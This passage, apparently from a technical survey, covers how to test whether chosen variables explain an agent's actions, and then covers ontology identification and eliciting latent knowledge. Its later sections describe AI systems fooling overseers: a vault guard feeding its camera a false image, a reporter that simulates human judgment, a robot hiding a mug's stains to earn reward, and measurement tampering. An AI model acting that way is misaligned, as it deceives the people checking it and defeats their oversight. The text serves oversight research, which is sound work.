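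The theorem's definition of a general agent is also strict. In the original version, the agent must do well on every goal up to a certain length. Cifuentes shows that goals offering a choice between two alternatives are enough, but they must still cover every transition the researcher wants to recover. A robot that has only fetched mugs and can't pursue a goal about who owns them doesn't meet this condition, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to know anything about ownership.

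## Testing whether the chosen variables explain what the agent does

A network can encode a variable that has no effect on its actions, so finding the schema's variables inside an agent doesn't show that they explain its behavior. A designer who says that a schema accounts for an agent could mean any of four things:

- Someone can decode each variable from the agent's activations, for example with a probe.
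- The variables together predict the agent's actions.
- The agent uses the variables, so changing one inside the network changes the action to match.
- The variables are enough for acting well, so an agent that knew only their values would lose nothing.

A schema can be enough to predict what an agent does without being enough to do the task, so these claims need separate tests. For example, a robot that always stands still is perfectly predictable from an empty schema, but an empty schema lacks the information needed to fetch a mug.

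### The action deficit

The *action deficit* is the information about the agent's next action A that the history H holds and the schema Z does not. It is the counterpart, for actions, of the prediction deficit. Because an agent can act only on its history, it equals

$$I(H; A \mid Z) = \mathrm{Ent}(A \mid Z) - \mathrm{Ent}(A \mid H).$$

Ent(A | Z) is the uncertainty about the action for someone who knows only the schema's values, and Ent(A | H) is the uncertainty for someone who knows the whole history. The subtraction matters when an agent acts partly at random. If a robot tosses a fair coin to choose between two cupboards, someone who knows the whole history can predict its choice no better than someone who knows only the schema's values, so the deficit is zero.

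Suppose a robot's charger is behind a door, and a button toggles the door between open and shut. The robot needs the door open when its battery is low and keeps it shut otherwise. It therefore presses the button when exactly one of "the door is open" and "the battery is low" is true, so its action is the exclusive-or of the two.

If each statement is true half the time, independently of the other, the robot presses the button half the time, and the uncertainty about its action is 1 bit. Knowing only that the door is open doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the robot then presses only if the battery is fine, which is still an even chance. Knowing only the battery level doesn't reduce it either. Each variable alone leaves a deficit of 1 bit, the same as an empty schema, while the two together leave no deficit.

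A designer who added candidate variables one at a time, keeping only those that improved the forecast, would discard both. Starting with a long list and removing variables one at a time works better here, because removing either of the two raises the deficit from 0 to 1 bit. But if the list also includes a warning light that comes on when the battery is low, removing the light or the battery level alone makes no difference, so the designer has to test again after each removal.

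A useless schema can also have a deficit of zero. A variable called "about to press the button" would predict the action perfectly and explain nothing, so each variable needs a definition that someone can apply without knowing the action. The values should describe what the agent believes rather than what is true. If the mug is in cupboard 3 and the robot doesn't know where it is, the true location doesn't explain why the robot opens cupboard 1. The deficit covers only the next action, unlike the canonical agent model, which groups histories by all their future actions.

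### Estimating the deficit from recorded runs

A designer can estimate the action deficit without changing the agent:

1. Record many runs, noting the schema's values, the agent's activations and its action at each decision.
2. Set aside whole situations, such as particular rooms or tasks, for testing.
3. Train one model to predict the action from the schema's values, and another to predict it from those values plus the activations.
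4. Compare the two models' log loss on the situations set aside.

If the activations lower the loss by 0.3 bits, the estimated deficit is 0.3 bits. The estimate depends on how good both models are. A linear model given both the door and the battery level predicts whether the robot will press the button no better than chance, because the answer is an exclusive-or of the two, which a linear model can't compute. A complete schema would then appear to be missing a full bit. A model that uses the activations poorly hides a real deficit.

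The second model is unnecessary when the agent reports a probability for each action, such as a language model choosing from a short list, because those probabilities give Ent(A | H) directly. Activations are still useful for finding out what the chosen variables are missing, because a designer can examine the situations where activations help most and look for common features.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a related measure for classifiers. Their *completeness score* is

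$$\eta = \frac{\text{best accuracy from the concepts} - a_r}{\text{accuracy of the network} - a_r},$$

where a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. A score of 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means that they recover all of the network's accuracy. To find the best accuracy, the researchers train a small network to turn the concept values back into activations, then pass these through the original network's remaining layers. The score therefore depends on how this particular network processes the concepts. They also use the exclusive-or as a warning: when the answer is the exclusive-or of many independent fair bits, a list that omits just one of them scores 0.

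On movie reviews, four concepts scored 0.97 for a network that was 90% accurate. Since guessing is right 50% of the time, that score means the concepts alone gave about 89% accuracy. But the formula compares both sets of predictions with the correct labels, not with each other, and two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to a fifth of the cases. To test whether a schema explains an agent, a designer should replace the correct label with the action the agent took, even when that action was a mistake.

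*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) treats a low completeness score as a reason to label more concepts. It contrasts completeness with an older measure that only shows whether a concept is related to the output. Several concepts can each be mildly related to the output while the most important one is missing.

A high score also needs checking. The "four concepts" were four numbers for each ten-word stretch of a review, so a long review produced many numbers, and these could contain more information than the concepts' names suggest.

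### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when the value a model gives for a concept carries information that isn't part of the concept. Researchers know it best from concept bottleneck models, which first predict labeled concepts and then predict the answer from them.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained such a model on images of handwritten digits. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. The researchers removed every four and five from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no", and the concepts should have been useless. The model still got 69% right, where guessing gets 50%. Its concept values were probabilities, and even a small probability of being a four depends on how much a digit looks like a four, which helps to identify the digit. The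 researchers had trained the concept predictor before the rest of the model, so training the two together didn't cause the leak.

In another experiment, the task was to predict whether at least two of three independent statements were true, but the concept list covered only two of them. A model given the true values of those two had an AUC (a measure of ranking accuracy, where 1 is perfect) of 0.875, the best possible score without the third statement. A bottleneck model with the same two concepts, trained jointly with the task, scored 0.999 by encoding the third statement in the exact values of the other two.

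The same thing could happen with the robot's door. Suppose the belief head gives "the door is open" a probability of 0.97 when the battery is fine and 0.93 when it is low. Anyone would read either number as the robot thinking the door is open. But the exact number also shows whether the battery is low, so a schema containing only the door would appear to have no action deficit. Rounding both numbers to "open" removes the battery information and makes the deficit visible.

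Rounding is only a partial solution because it discards degrees of belief, and a robot should act differently at 0.6 and at 0.97. Researchers who can calculate the correct probability from the history can use it in place of the agent's own number. Otherwise, a few broad levels of certainty are a reasonable compromise. Mahinpei and colleagues also found that yes-or-no values can leak information when there are enough of them. Even a modest number of meaningless ones captured a surprising amount about the digit images.

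*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures leakage as how much better the model's concept values predict the answer than the true concept labels do. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) measures the extra information in bits, and found that the stability of the result depends on the classifier used to estimate it. Low leakage doesn't show that a model relies on its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design had almost no leakage because it predicted the answer from the image and ignored its own concepts.

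*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is desirable. Concept lists for real tasks are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will be less accurate. The paper proposes training models to also do well when a person supplies the correct value of every concept, so that these corrections still work despite the leakage. This is sensible for a designer who wants performance, but leakage is a problem for one who is testing an explanation, because it makes an incomplete schema look complete.

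### Situations that never vary

Like the prediction deficit, the action deficit is an average, so it can miss a variable that hardly changes in the test situations. If the robot's battery is low in only 2% of test situations, a schema containing only the door leaves a deficit of 0.14 bits instead of 1. If someone charges the robot before every test, the deficit is zero, and the door alone seems to explain everything the robot does. Runs recorded from normal operation can also miss the battery, because a robot that manages its battery well rarely runs low.

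The designer needs to vary conditions that normally stay fixed or change together, including conditions outside the schema, because more runs of the same kind wouldn't help. It is useful to build pairs of situations with different histories but the same schema values, much like the strict pairs for phones. If the agent behaves differently in the two situations with randomness switched off, the schema is missing something that affects its actions. One such pair is enough to prove this, however rare the situation, but as with the phones, someone has to suspect the missing variable before they can build the pair.

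### Letting the agent act only from its written beliefs

Instead of predicting the agent's actions from its beliefs, a designer can make the agent act on those beliefs without seeing its history. In *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025), the agent makes two separate calls to a language model at each step. The first call rewrites the agent's beliefs in ordinary language, using its previous beliefs, its last action and the new observation. The second chooses an action from only the task instructions and the new beliefs. The history can affect the action only through the written text, so the action deficit relative to that text is zero by construction. The designer still has to test whether the text is enough for the agent to act well.

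The researchers tested three models on five tasks, including the word game Wordle, the code-breaking game Mastermind and a customer-service simulation. When the models acted from only their written beliefs instead of the full history, success fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Where the drop was large, models that wrote beliefs but kept the history generally did better than models that had only the beliefs, so writing down beliefs was probably not the cause.

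Such a drop doesn't necessarily mean the beliefs covered the wrong variables. In many cases the model had left out information or filled it in wrongly, for example by assuming that a secret code couldn't contain repeated digits or by recalling moves it had never made. The agent had no history to check against, so the error carried over to later steps. Telling a poor choice of variables from wrong values requires supplying the correct values, as Kumar and colleagues did with their hand-written belief model. They also left the language models' weights unchanged, so their results apply to the original agents.

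A bottleneck also has to be narrow to be informative. By step 20, the written beliefs averaged 21% of the length of the history for DeepSeek V3, 27% for R1 and 52% for Gemini. On two of the guessing games, Gemini's beliefs were longer than the history because it copied every answer word for word, so success there would not show which facts matter.

Lidayan and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to act through its beliefs. In a three-character code-breaking game, the trained model averaged 9.7 wrong guesses with the full history and 10.8 with beliefs alone. When the training also rewarded beliefs that listed exactly the characters still possible in each position, the beliefs-only average dropped to 9.0. In a programming task where the agent had to question a simulated user, a more general reward for informative beliefs narrowed the gap between beliefs alone and the full history,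 but the final code still passed fewer tests (47.9%, compared with 51.9% with the full history).

These results show that an agent can learn to act well from short written beliefs, but not that the original agent was already using those beliefs. Training through a bottleneck changes both what the agent writes and how it responds to what it has written, so these results are about a new agent. This isn't a problem if the designer intends to deploy the new agent. If the purpose is to explain an agent already in use, only the test without retraining is relevant, and even then the agent may do badly partly because it isn't used to working without its history.

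### Swapping one belief between two runs

To find out whether an agent uses a variable, researchers change it inside the network and watch what happens. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, do this with *interchange interventions*, which copy part of the network's activity from one run into another. For the robot and its door, the test would go like this:

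1. State a hypothesis. The network works out whether the door is open and whether the battery is low, and presses the button if exactly one is true.
2. Choose a place in the network that might hold "the door is open".
3. Run the network on a base situation, with the door open and the battery fine. The robot presses the button.
4. Run it on a source situation, with the door shut and the battery low. The robot presses the button again.
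5. Repeat the base run, but replace the activations at the chosen place with those from the source run, and let the rest of the network continue.
6. Compare the result with the hypothesis. The network should now act as though the door were shut and the battery fine, so the robot should *not* press the button.

This pair is a good test because the robot presses the button in both ordinary runs, so it would still have pressed it if the swap had also carried over the battery level or the decision itself. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the network does what the hypothesis predicts.

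Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, supposedly by adding the first two and then the third. If part of the network stores the first sum, copying its activations from the run on 4, 5 and 6 into the run on 1, 2 and 3 should produce 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. They applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A BERT-based network with 88% accuracy partly matched the step-by-step logic used to label the sentences, while a network with 46% accuracy didn't match it at all.

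Networks rarely keep a variable in its own set of neurons, so researchers now usually search for it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes the standard method, distributed alignment search. It leaves the network unchanged and learns a rotation of its activations so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates gives the results the hypothesis predicts. The rotation is an example of an *alignment map*, which links the network's activations to the variables in the hypothesis.

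### Alignment maps that fit anything

A search can succeed because the network contains the variable or because the map is flexible enough to create the right effect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, almost any algorithm for a task can be matched to almost any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activations that produce it. The map can then identify the inputs from their activations, compute the output the hypothesis predicts, and set the activations to produce it.

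The researchers also found such maps in practice. In their test, a language model reads about one person giving something to another and has to name the recipient. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map will work on new inputs, and accuracy was low when the test used names that hadn't appeared in training. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy followed the model's task accuracy more closely during training, though it was sometimes higher.

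Linear maps can mislead too. Allowing only linear maps seems natural because, as *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points out, nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that stores a causally important variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do store variables this way. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains how a linear map can mislead, using the deliberately absurd hypothesis that a language model chooses "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman".

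Suppose one direction in the activations records gender, with −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", but doesn't affect the verb. A second direction controls whether the verb is singular or plural. We then replace a "man" sentence's activations along the diagonal between these directions with those from a "woman" sentence. Because the sentences differ by 2 in gender, the swap shifts the activations by 1 along each direction. Both sentences have the same grammatical number, but the shift along the second direction may be enough to change "is" to "are". The swap then appears to show that gender controls the verb.

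The researchers found such a "parasite feature" in a real language model, Pythia-1B, with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They found another when testing a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers by working out whether to carry a one. The model gets 99.1% of these sums right. Rotations had failed to locate a "carry" variable. The more flexible map found two dimensions that controlled the tens digit as expected, but deleting them only lowered accuracy to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model evidently didn't depend on the supposed carry variable, although networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

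A more direct check is to move the activations to many points in the two dimensions and record the output at each. If the variable is genuine, activations from ordinary inputs already lie in the region that produces their output. For the parasite features, they all lay in an area where the intervention did not change the output, and only the swap pushed them out of it.

### The belief–action gap

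*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026) applies several of these tests to one agent. The agent, the language model gpt-oss-20b, had to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. At each step it received a text picture of the whole grid and was told whether it had the key, but had no record of earlier steps. The researchers analyzed 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions and compared the action the model chose after reasoning with the one it gave when forced to answer immediately.

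Probes were trained for three variables: the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Before reasoning, the probes were always right about the key and the door in situations not used for training. They found the exact position 35% of the time but came within one square 96% of the time. After reasoning, accuracy fell to about 89% for the key and the door and 13% for exact position.

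The researchers combined the three probes into a belief over the 142 possible states. They also estimated how much the agent valued each state by finding values that made its actual choices look as sensible as possible, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Let V(s, a) be the estimated value of the state that action a leads to from state s. The *regret* of an action is how far its value falls short of the best action's in the true state. Averaged over the belief, the regret splits into two parts:

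$$\underbrace{\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[V(s, a')] - \mathbb{E}[V(s, a)]}_{\text{belief–action gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} V(s, a')\big] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[V(s, a')]}_{\text{value of knowing the state}}$$

Suppose a robot believes the mug is in the left cupboard with probability 0.6 and in the right one with probability 0.4, and finding it is worth 1. If the robot opens the right cupboard, its expected regret is 0.6. Of this, 0.2 is the belief–action gap, because by its own beliefs opening the left cupboard was worth 0.6 and opening the right one only 0.4. The other 0.4 comes from not knowing where the mug is, because even the left cupboard has a 0.4 chance of not having the mug.

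| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise. They acknowledge that both the beliefs and the values are estimates. The estimated values are a serious weakness because they predict only 45.2% of the agent's actions after reasoning and 29.2% before it, where chance is 25%. If they rank the actions wrongly, an agent that acts perfectly on its own beliefs and values will still appear to have a gap. Poorly fitted values may therefore account for part of the 0.268 gap after reasoning and an even larger part of the 0.467 gap before it. The researchers also estimated the values separately before and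 after reasoning, so the drop in the gap could partly reflect a change in how well the values fit.

A control experiment in a related four-room task helps locate the source of the misfit. The same method predicted 45.4% of the agent's own actions but 96.0% of a perfect planner's, so the activations contained enough information to rank the moves correctly. Either the agent failed to act on what it encoded, or its choices depended on something that a value for each state can't express.

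The value of knowing the state is also hard to interpret here, because the agent could see the whole grid and had nothing to be uncertain about. The value probably rose from 0.214 to 0.314 because the position was harder to decode from the last words of the reasoning than from the end of the prompt.

The grid's layout never changed in this experiment, so position, key and door determined everything the model received. This makes the action deficit zero by design relative to the true values of those variables, unless the history includes the reasoning the model has just written. When the researchers combined the grid from one decision with partial reasoning from another, the model gave the action that matched the reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the action that matched the grid only 0.13 to 0.17. A schema for an agent that reasons in writing may therefore need to cover what it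 has written as well as what it has seen.

Editing activations had much less effect. The edits covered up to 12 words or word fragments at the end of the reasoning, where the researchers could predict fairly well how settled the model's choice was. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations in this stretch with those from another decision produced the other decision's action in 20.8% of cases. The model may have recovered the right action from the earlier text, which the edits did not change. The edits targeted the choice of action, not the beliefs about position, key or door, so they do not test whether the agent used those beliefs.

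### A test protocol

The first test below requires the fewest resources. A designer should choose the test situations before looking at any results and include conditions that rarely occur in normal operation.

| Test | Result that counts as a failure | What the failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Decode each variable from the activations in new situations | The probe does little better than one trained on an untrained network | The agent lacks the variable, or stores it in a form the probe can't read, as with "mine" and "yours" in Othello |
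| Predict actions from the whole schema, using rounded values | The agent's activations or its own probabilities predict much better | The schema omits something that affects the actions, or the predictor is too simple to combine the variables |
| Compare situations with equal schema values but different histories | The agent acts differently, with randomness switched off | The schema omits something, even if the average deficit is small |
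| Swap one variable between runs, using a simple alignment map | The action doesn't change as the hypothesis predicts | The agent doesn't use the variable in that form, or keeps another copy elsewhere |
| Repeat the search for an alignment map on an untrained network | The swaps work there too | The map creates the effect, so the earlier success is not evidence |
| Delete the directions that the map found | The agent behaves as before | The variable may be a parasite feature, or the network can compensate |
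| Give the same agent correct schema values in place of its history | It performs worse than with the history and the values together | The schema is not enough for this agent to act well, or the agent can't work without its usual input |

When a failure has two possible explanations, the designer has to find out which is correct before changing the schema. For example, if a more flexible predictor removes an apparent action deficit, the variables were sufficient, and adding another would only add labeling work.

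A schema can pass every test and still be unsuitable for oversight. If the robot hands the blue mug to a guest whether or not a housemate has called it private, ownership doesn't help explain that action. A schema without ownership would therefore pass, even though an overseer would want ownership included.

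## Ontology identification: finding human concepts inside another model

An overseer who wants to check what a robot believes about ownership must find what, if anything, in the robot's model corresponds to ownership. An *ontology* is the set of things, properties and relations that a person or model uses to describe the world. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding the counterpart of a concept from a person's ontology in a model that uses different variables. The match has to hold wherever the overseer relies on it, including in situations where no person could say what the right answer is.

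Nanda and colleagues could compare their "mine" and "yours" probes with the true Othello board at every position. An overseer may have no record of the true state in the situations that matter most.

### Goals written in an old ontology

Researchers first studied the problem for an agent's goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose programmers define its goal in terms of its model of the world. If the agent later adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined, which de Blanc called an *ontological crisis*.

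In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc looked for a map that turns each new position into probabilities over the old ones, together with a map in the other direction, chosen so that each model could reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. The best maps from ten runs of a search program matched the positions like this:

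| New position | Old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about 0.5 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The goal carries over well because only the new right-hand end maps to the old one. But if the goal had been to stand one step from the right-hand end, the same map would give position 4 a value of 1 and position 3 a value of about 0.5, although nobody decided that the middle of the corridor was half as good.

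Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the harder problem of specifying an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. The goal seems precise, since diamond consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four others. In an example from a companion page, *ontology identification*, the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent's model represents a carbon atom as a basic object with the code 6, so they tell the agent to maximize the number of 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. When the agent switches to a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, the new model has no 6s to count. A person would redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons, but nobody had a general rule for doing this in an arbitrary new model.

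Forbidding new models doesn't help. An agent that can consider only universes made of basic atoms might explain nuclear experiments by supposing that a giant computer, itself made of atoms, is simulating them. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside that computer. According to the page, the problem should arise long before an agent discovers new physics, because the agent may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

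In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth applies the question to everyday concepts. People mostly care about latent variables in their own models, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see. They care about the true values of these variables. Someone who wants a friend to be happy doesn't just want to believe that the friend is happy. Wentworth asks which variables in the world, or in another model, these latent variables correspond to.

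The human concept "tree" has a counterpart in another model because examining one tree helps any observer predict what others are like. Work on natural latents later developed this idea. "Ghost" probably has no counterpart, so an AI system that tries to make ghosts happy has nothing to act on. Ownership is less clear, since it leaves no physical mark on a mug, but knowing who owns the mug can help predict complaints.

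### A vault with two possible reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned the problem into one about training. Their report for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault:

1. A *predictor* takes the first part of a camera recording and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
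2. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.
3. Some of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false image of it.
4. To predict that false image, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering. The designers therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the predictor's internal activity.
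5. People supply the training answers, using only situations where they can tell what happened.

The reporter is much like a belief head, except that its targets come from people instead of a log. Two different reporters would fit all the training answers. The *direct translator* infers where the diamond is from the predictor's variables and reports it in human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and outputs that conclusion.

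| Situation | Predicted video | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief walks out with the diamond | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens | Diamond, with tape visible | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a perfect false image | Diamond | None that anyone can trust | No | Yes |

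Labeling another million situations of the same kind would add rows like the first three, where the two reporters agree and so have the same loss. These labels don't determine which reporter training will produce. Labeling errors favor the human simulator, which is the wrong one. If the video fools people in 10 of 1,000 training situations, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990.

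With a simulator's log, a designer could tell the two reporters apart, because the log would record that the diamond was missing even if the camera still showed it. Without a log, a designer who ends up with the human simulator is no better off than before, since the system can still earn approval by fooling people.

### Two remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game. One side proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other tries to describe a possible predictor for which that training would produce the wrong reporter. A single plausible case defeats the proposal, because they want a method that still works when AI systems are far more capable than people.

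One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observers check flaws 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates these observers would answer "yes" where the operator's label is "no", so training would penalize it.

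But training could produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough person who checks all 100 flaws. That reporter fits the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. It fails only when the system exploits something that no person understands, such as an unknown effect in the camera's transistors. No operator could have included such a case in the training data. Giving the operator AI assistants to explain new science would let the operator label more cases, but the reporter could then simulate a person with the same assistants.

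Another proposal keeps the same labels but penalizes complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator can find the diamond by checking each point.

The penalty can fail when the predictor's variables are much further from human concepts. Suppose that simulating a person takes 10 million parameters for any predictor. If the predictor represents solid objects, translating from it might take 1 million, so the penalty would favor the direct translator. But translating from a predictor that represents only fields and particles might take 50 million, and the penalty would then favor the human simulator.

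Christiano and colleagues also found counterexamples to penalties on computing time and on inconsistent answers, but considered these less conclusive. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. All the counterexamples involve imagined predictors, so they show how a method could fail but are little evidence of how often it would fail with real predictors.

### Perfect labels, wrong variable

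Any variable that people label can go wrong in the same way. Suppose annotators watch recordings of a kitchen and correctly label every mug as clean or dirty, and the belief head matches every label. The head may have learned "clean", or it may have learned "looks clean to someone watching the recording". If it learned the second, and the designer rewards the robot for mugs that the head classifies as clean, the robot can earn reward by turning a mug's stained side away from the camera.

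Calling the variable "clean" in the schema doesn't affect which meaning the network learns. Swapping the variable between two ordinary runs wouldn't show which one it learned, because the robot could act on the variable under either meaning. The designer needs cases where the two meanings give different answers and someone knows whether the mug is clean. For example, a person could put out mugs with stains on the far side, or test apparently clean ones for grease.

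This is the operator's remedy again, so the head could still learn "would pass every check the designer thought of". That is probably good enough in a kitchen, but it is less reassuring when the agent can predict the effects of its actions much better than the people checking it can. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) leaves known tampering out of its trusted data for a similar reason. Labeling those cases would require another measurement, which a capable system might also fool.

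### When no translation is the right one

The diamond is either in the vault or not, but for other concepts, a model can contain every relevant physical fact without settling whether the concept applies. For example, a carbon-14 atom forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. A goal written in terms of whole atoms doesn't specify whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, and *ontology identification* treats that choice as partly a question of what to value. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether the chipped cup with no handle is still a cup.

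The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a more general claim, known as the indeterminacy of translation, in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", because all three are present whenever a rabbit is. The linguist can ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one only after deciding how to translate "same", and a different translation of "same" can make a different meaning of "gavagai" fit the answers. Quine concluded that conflicting translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say, and that no further fact makes one of them correct.

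The two reporters give different answers about the perfect false image, and one of them is wrong, but nobody has a label that shows which. By contrast, Quine's translations agree in every observable case, so a designer can often ignore the difference between them. For example, a robot does the same thing whether it fetches a mug or all the undetached parts of a mug. The practical difficulty comes from translations that agree on familiar cases but diverge on strange ones, where people have never settled what they mean.

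Such cases are central to a debate over whether a method could automate ontology identification from a narrow set of labels. Given the labels people can supply, the method would produce a reporter guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", and guaranteed to answer "yes" in at least one case outside the labels. Since every "yes" would be reliable, the designer could add the new case to the labels and run the method again. Repeating this might eventually extend a few simple labels to cases that depend on what people value. Skeptics ask where the information about those values could have come from. They suspect that no method can provide both guarantees, though they have not proved it.

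One reply is that the method only needs to work for questions that have clear answers. If someone takes a diamond apart atom by atom and reassembles it, the reporter can output "ambiguous" for the question of whether it is the same diamond. A planner can then choose a plan that keeps the diamond unambiguously safe, and the repeated labeling can stop where the concept no longer clearly applies.

The skeptics answer that finding this boundary already requires knowing what people care about. Suppose a surgical robot turns a dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog will starve because its body can't use ordinary food. Turning a diamond into its mirror image makes no difference to its owner. The geometric change is the same in both cases, and labels for ordinary dogs and diamonds don't show that it matters only for the dog.

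A predictor that forecasts the dog's death contains the missing fact, so an overseer could find the problem by asking whether the dog will be able to eat, but only if they think to ask. This is a reason for a schema to include variables for the consequences people care about, as well as a value for ambiguous cases. *Constituting What Counts* goes further and argues against looking for one right ontology. It proposes an interface in which people define the objects and the machine infers the events that involve them.

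### Recovering answers that a model doesn't give

Researchers can't score a method on questions that nobody can answer, so they use questions with known answers and withhold some of those answers from the method.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". For example, Bob accepts the answer to an addition problem only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions, whose answers a person could check, and then used the probes to read the correct answers to Bob's hard questions from the model's activations.

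They scored the probes by AUROC (also called AUC), where 0.5 is chance. The best method averaged 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers (0.53) and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts (0.87).

These probes could have gone wrong in the same way as the reporter. On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn either. Probes in the middle layers mostly learned the correct answer, but those in later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

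Mallen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, which needs almost no labels. It looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers. It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, the use its inventors intended.

The experiment is better evidence about untruthful outputs than about mismatched ontologies. The researchers had trained every model on correct answers to Alice's questions, so training favored representing the concept that the probes were meant to detect. Later experiments have also mostly used concepts that people and models share, such as correct arithmetic. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) recovered the hidden word in a secret-word task like the one for activation oracles,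 both by questioning the model and by examining its activations.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no human labels. It searches for a set of true-or-false answers that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. This is attractive for tasks that people judge badly. When five annotators were asked which of two blog posts a man had written, their labels were only 60% accurate. But the method did no better than guessing when the researchers' hidden rule was to prefer poems containing the word "sun". A household's rule about who may use the blue mug is just as arbitrary, so someone has to tell the robot.

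*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering correct answers 84.7% of the time. As described, however, the method uses the correct answer to find the features that it then strengthens, so it couldn't help where nobody knows the answer.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to separate the truth from what a rater rewards by describing the rater in the prompt. Their model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It earned 1 point for spotting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing with one, depending on how suggestible the rater was described as being. When tested with a rater described as not suggestible at all, a description that did not appear in training, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Three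 of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree.

The broadest recent test is less encouraging. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use no labels and methods that use labels only from an easier task. They made the tests harder in three ways, and no method did well reliably on any of them:

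- **A more prominent feature than truth.** The researchers asked whether public statements were factually correct. Nearly every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.
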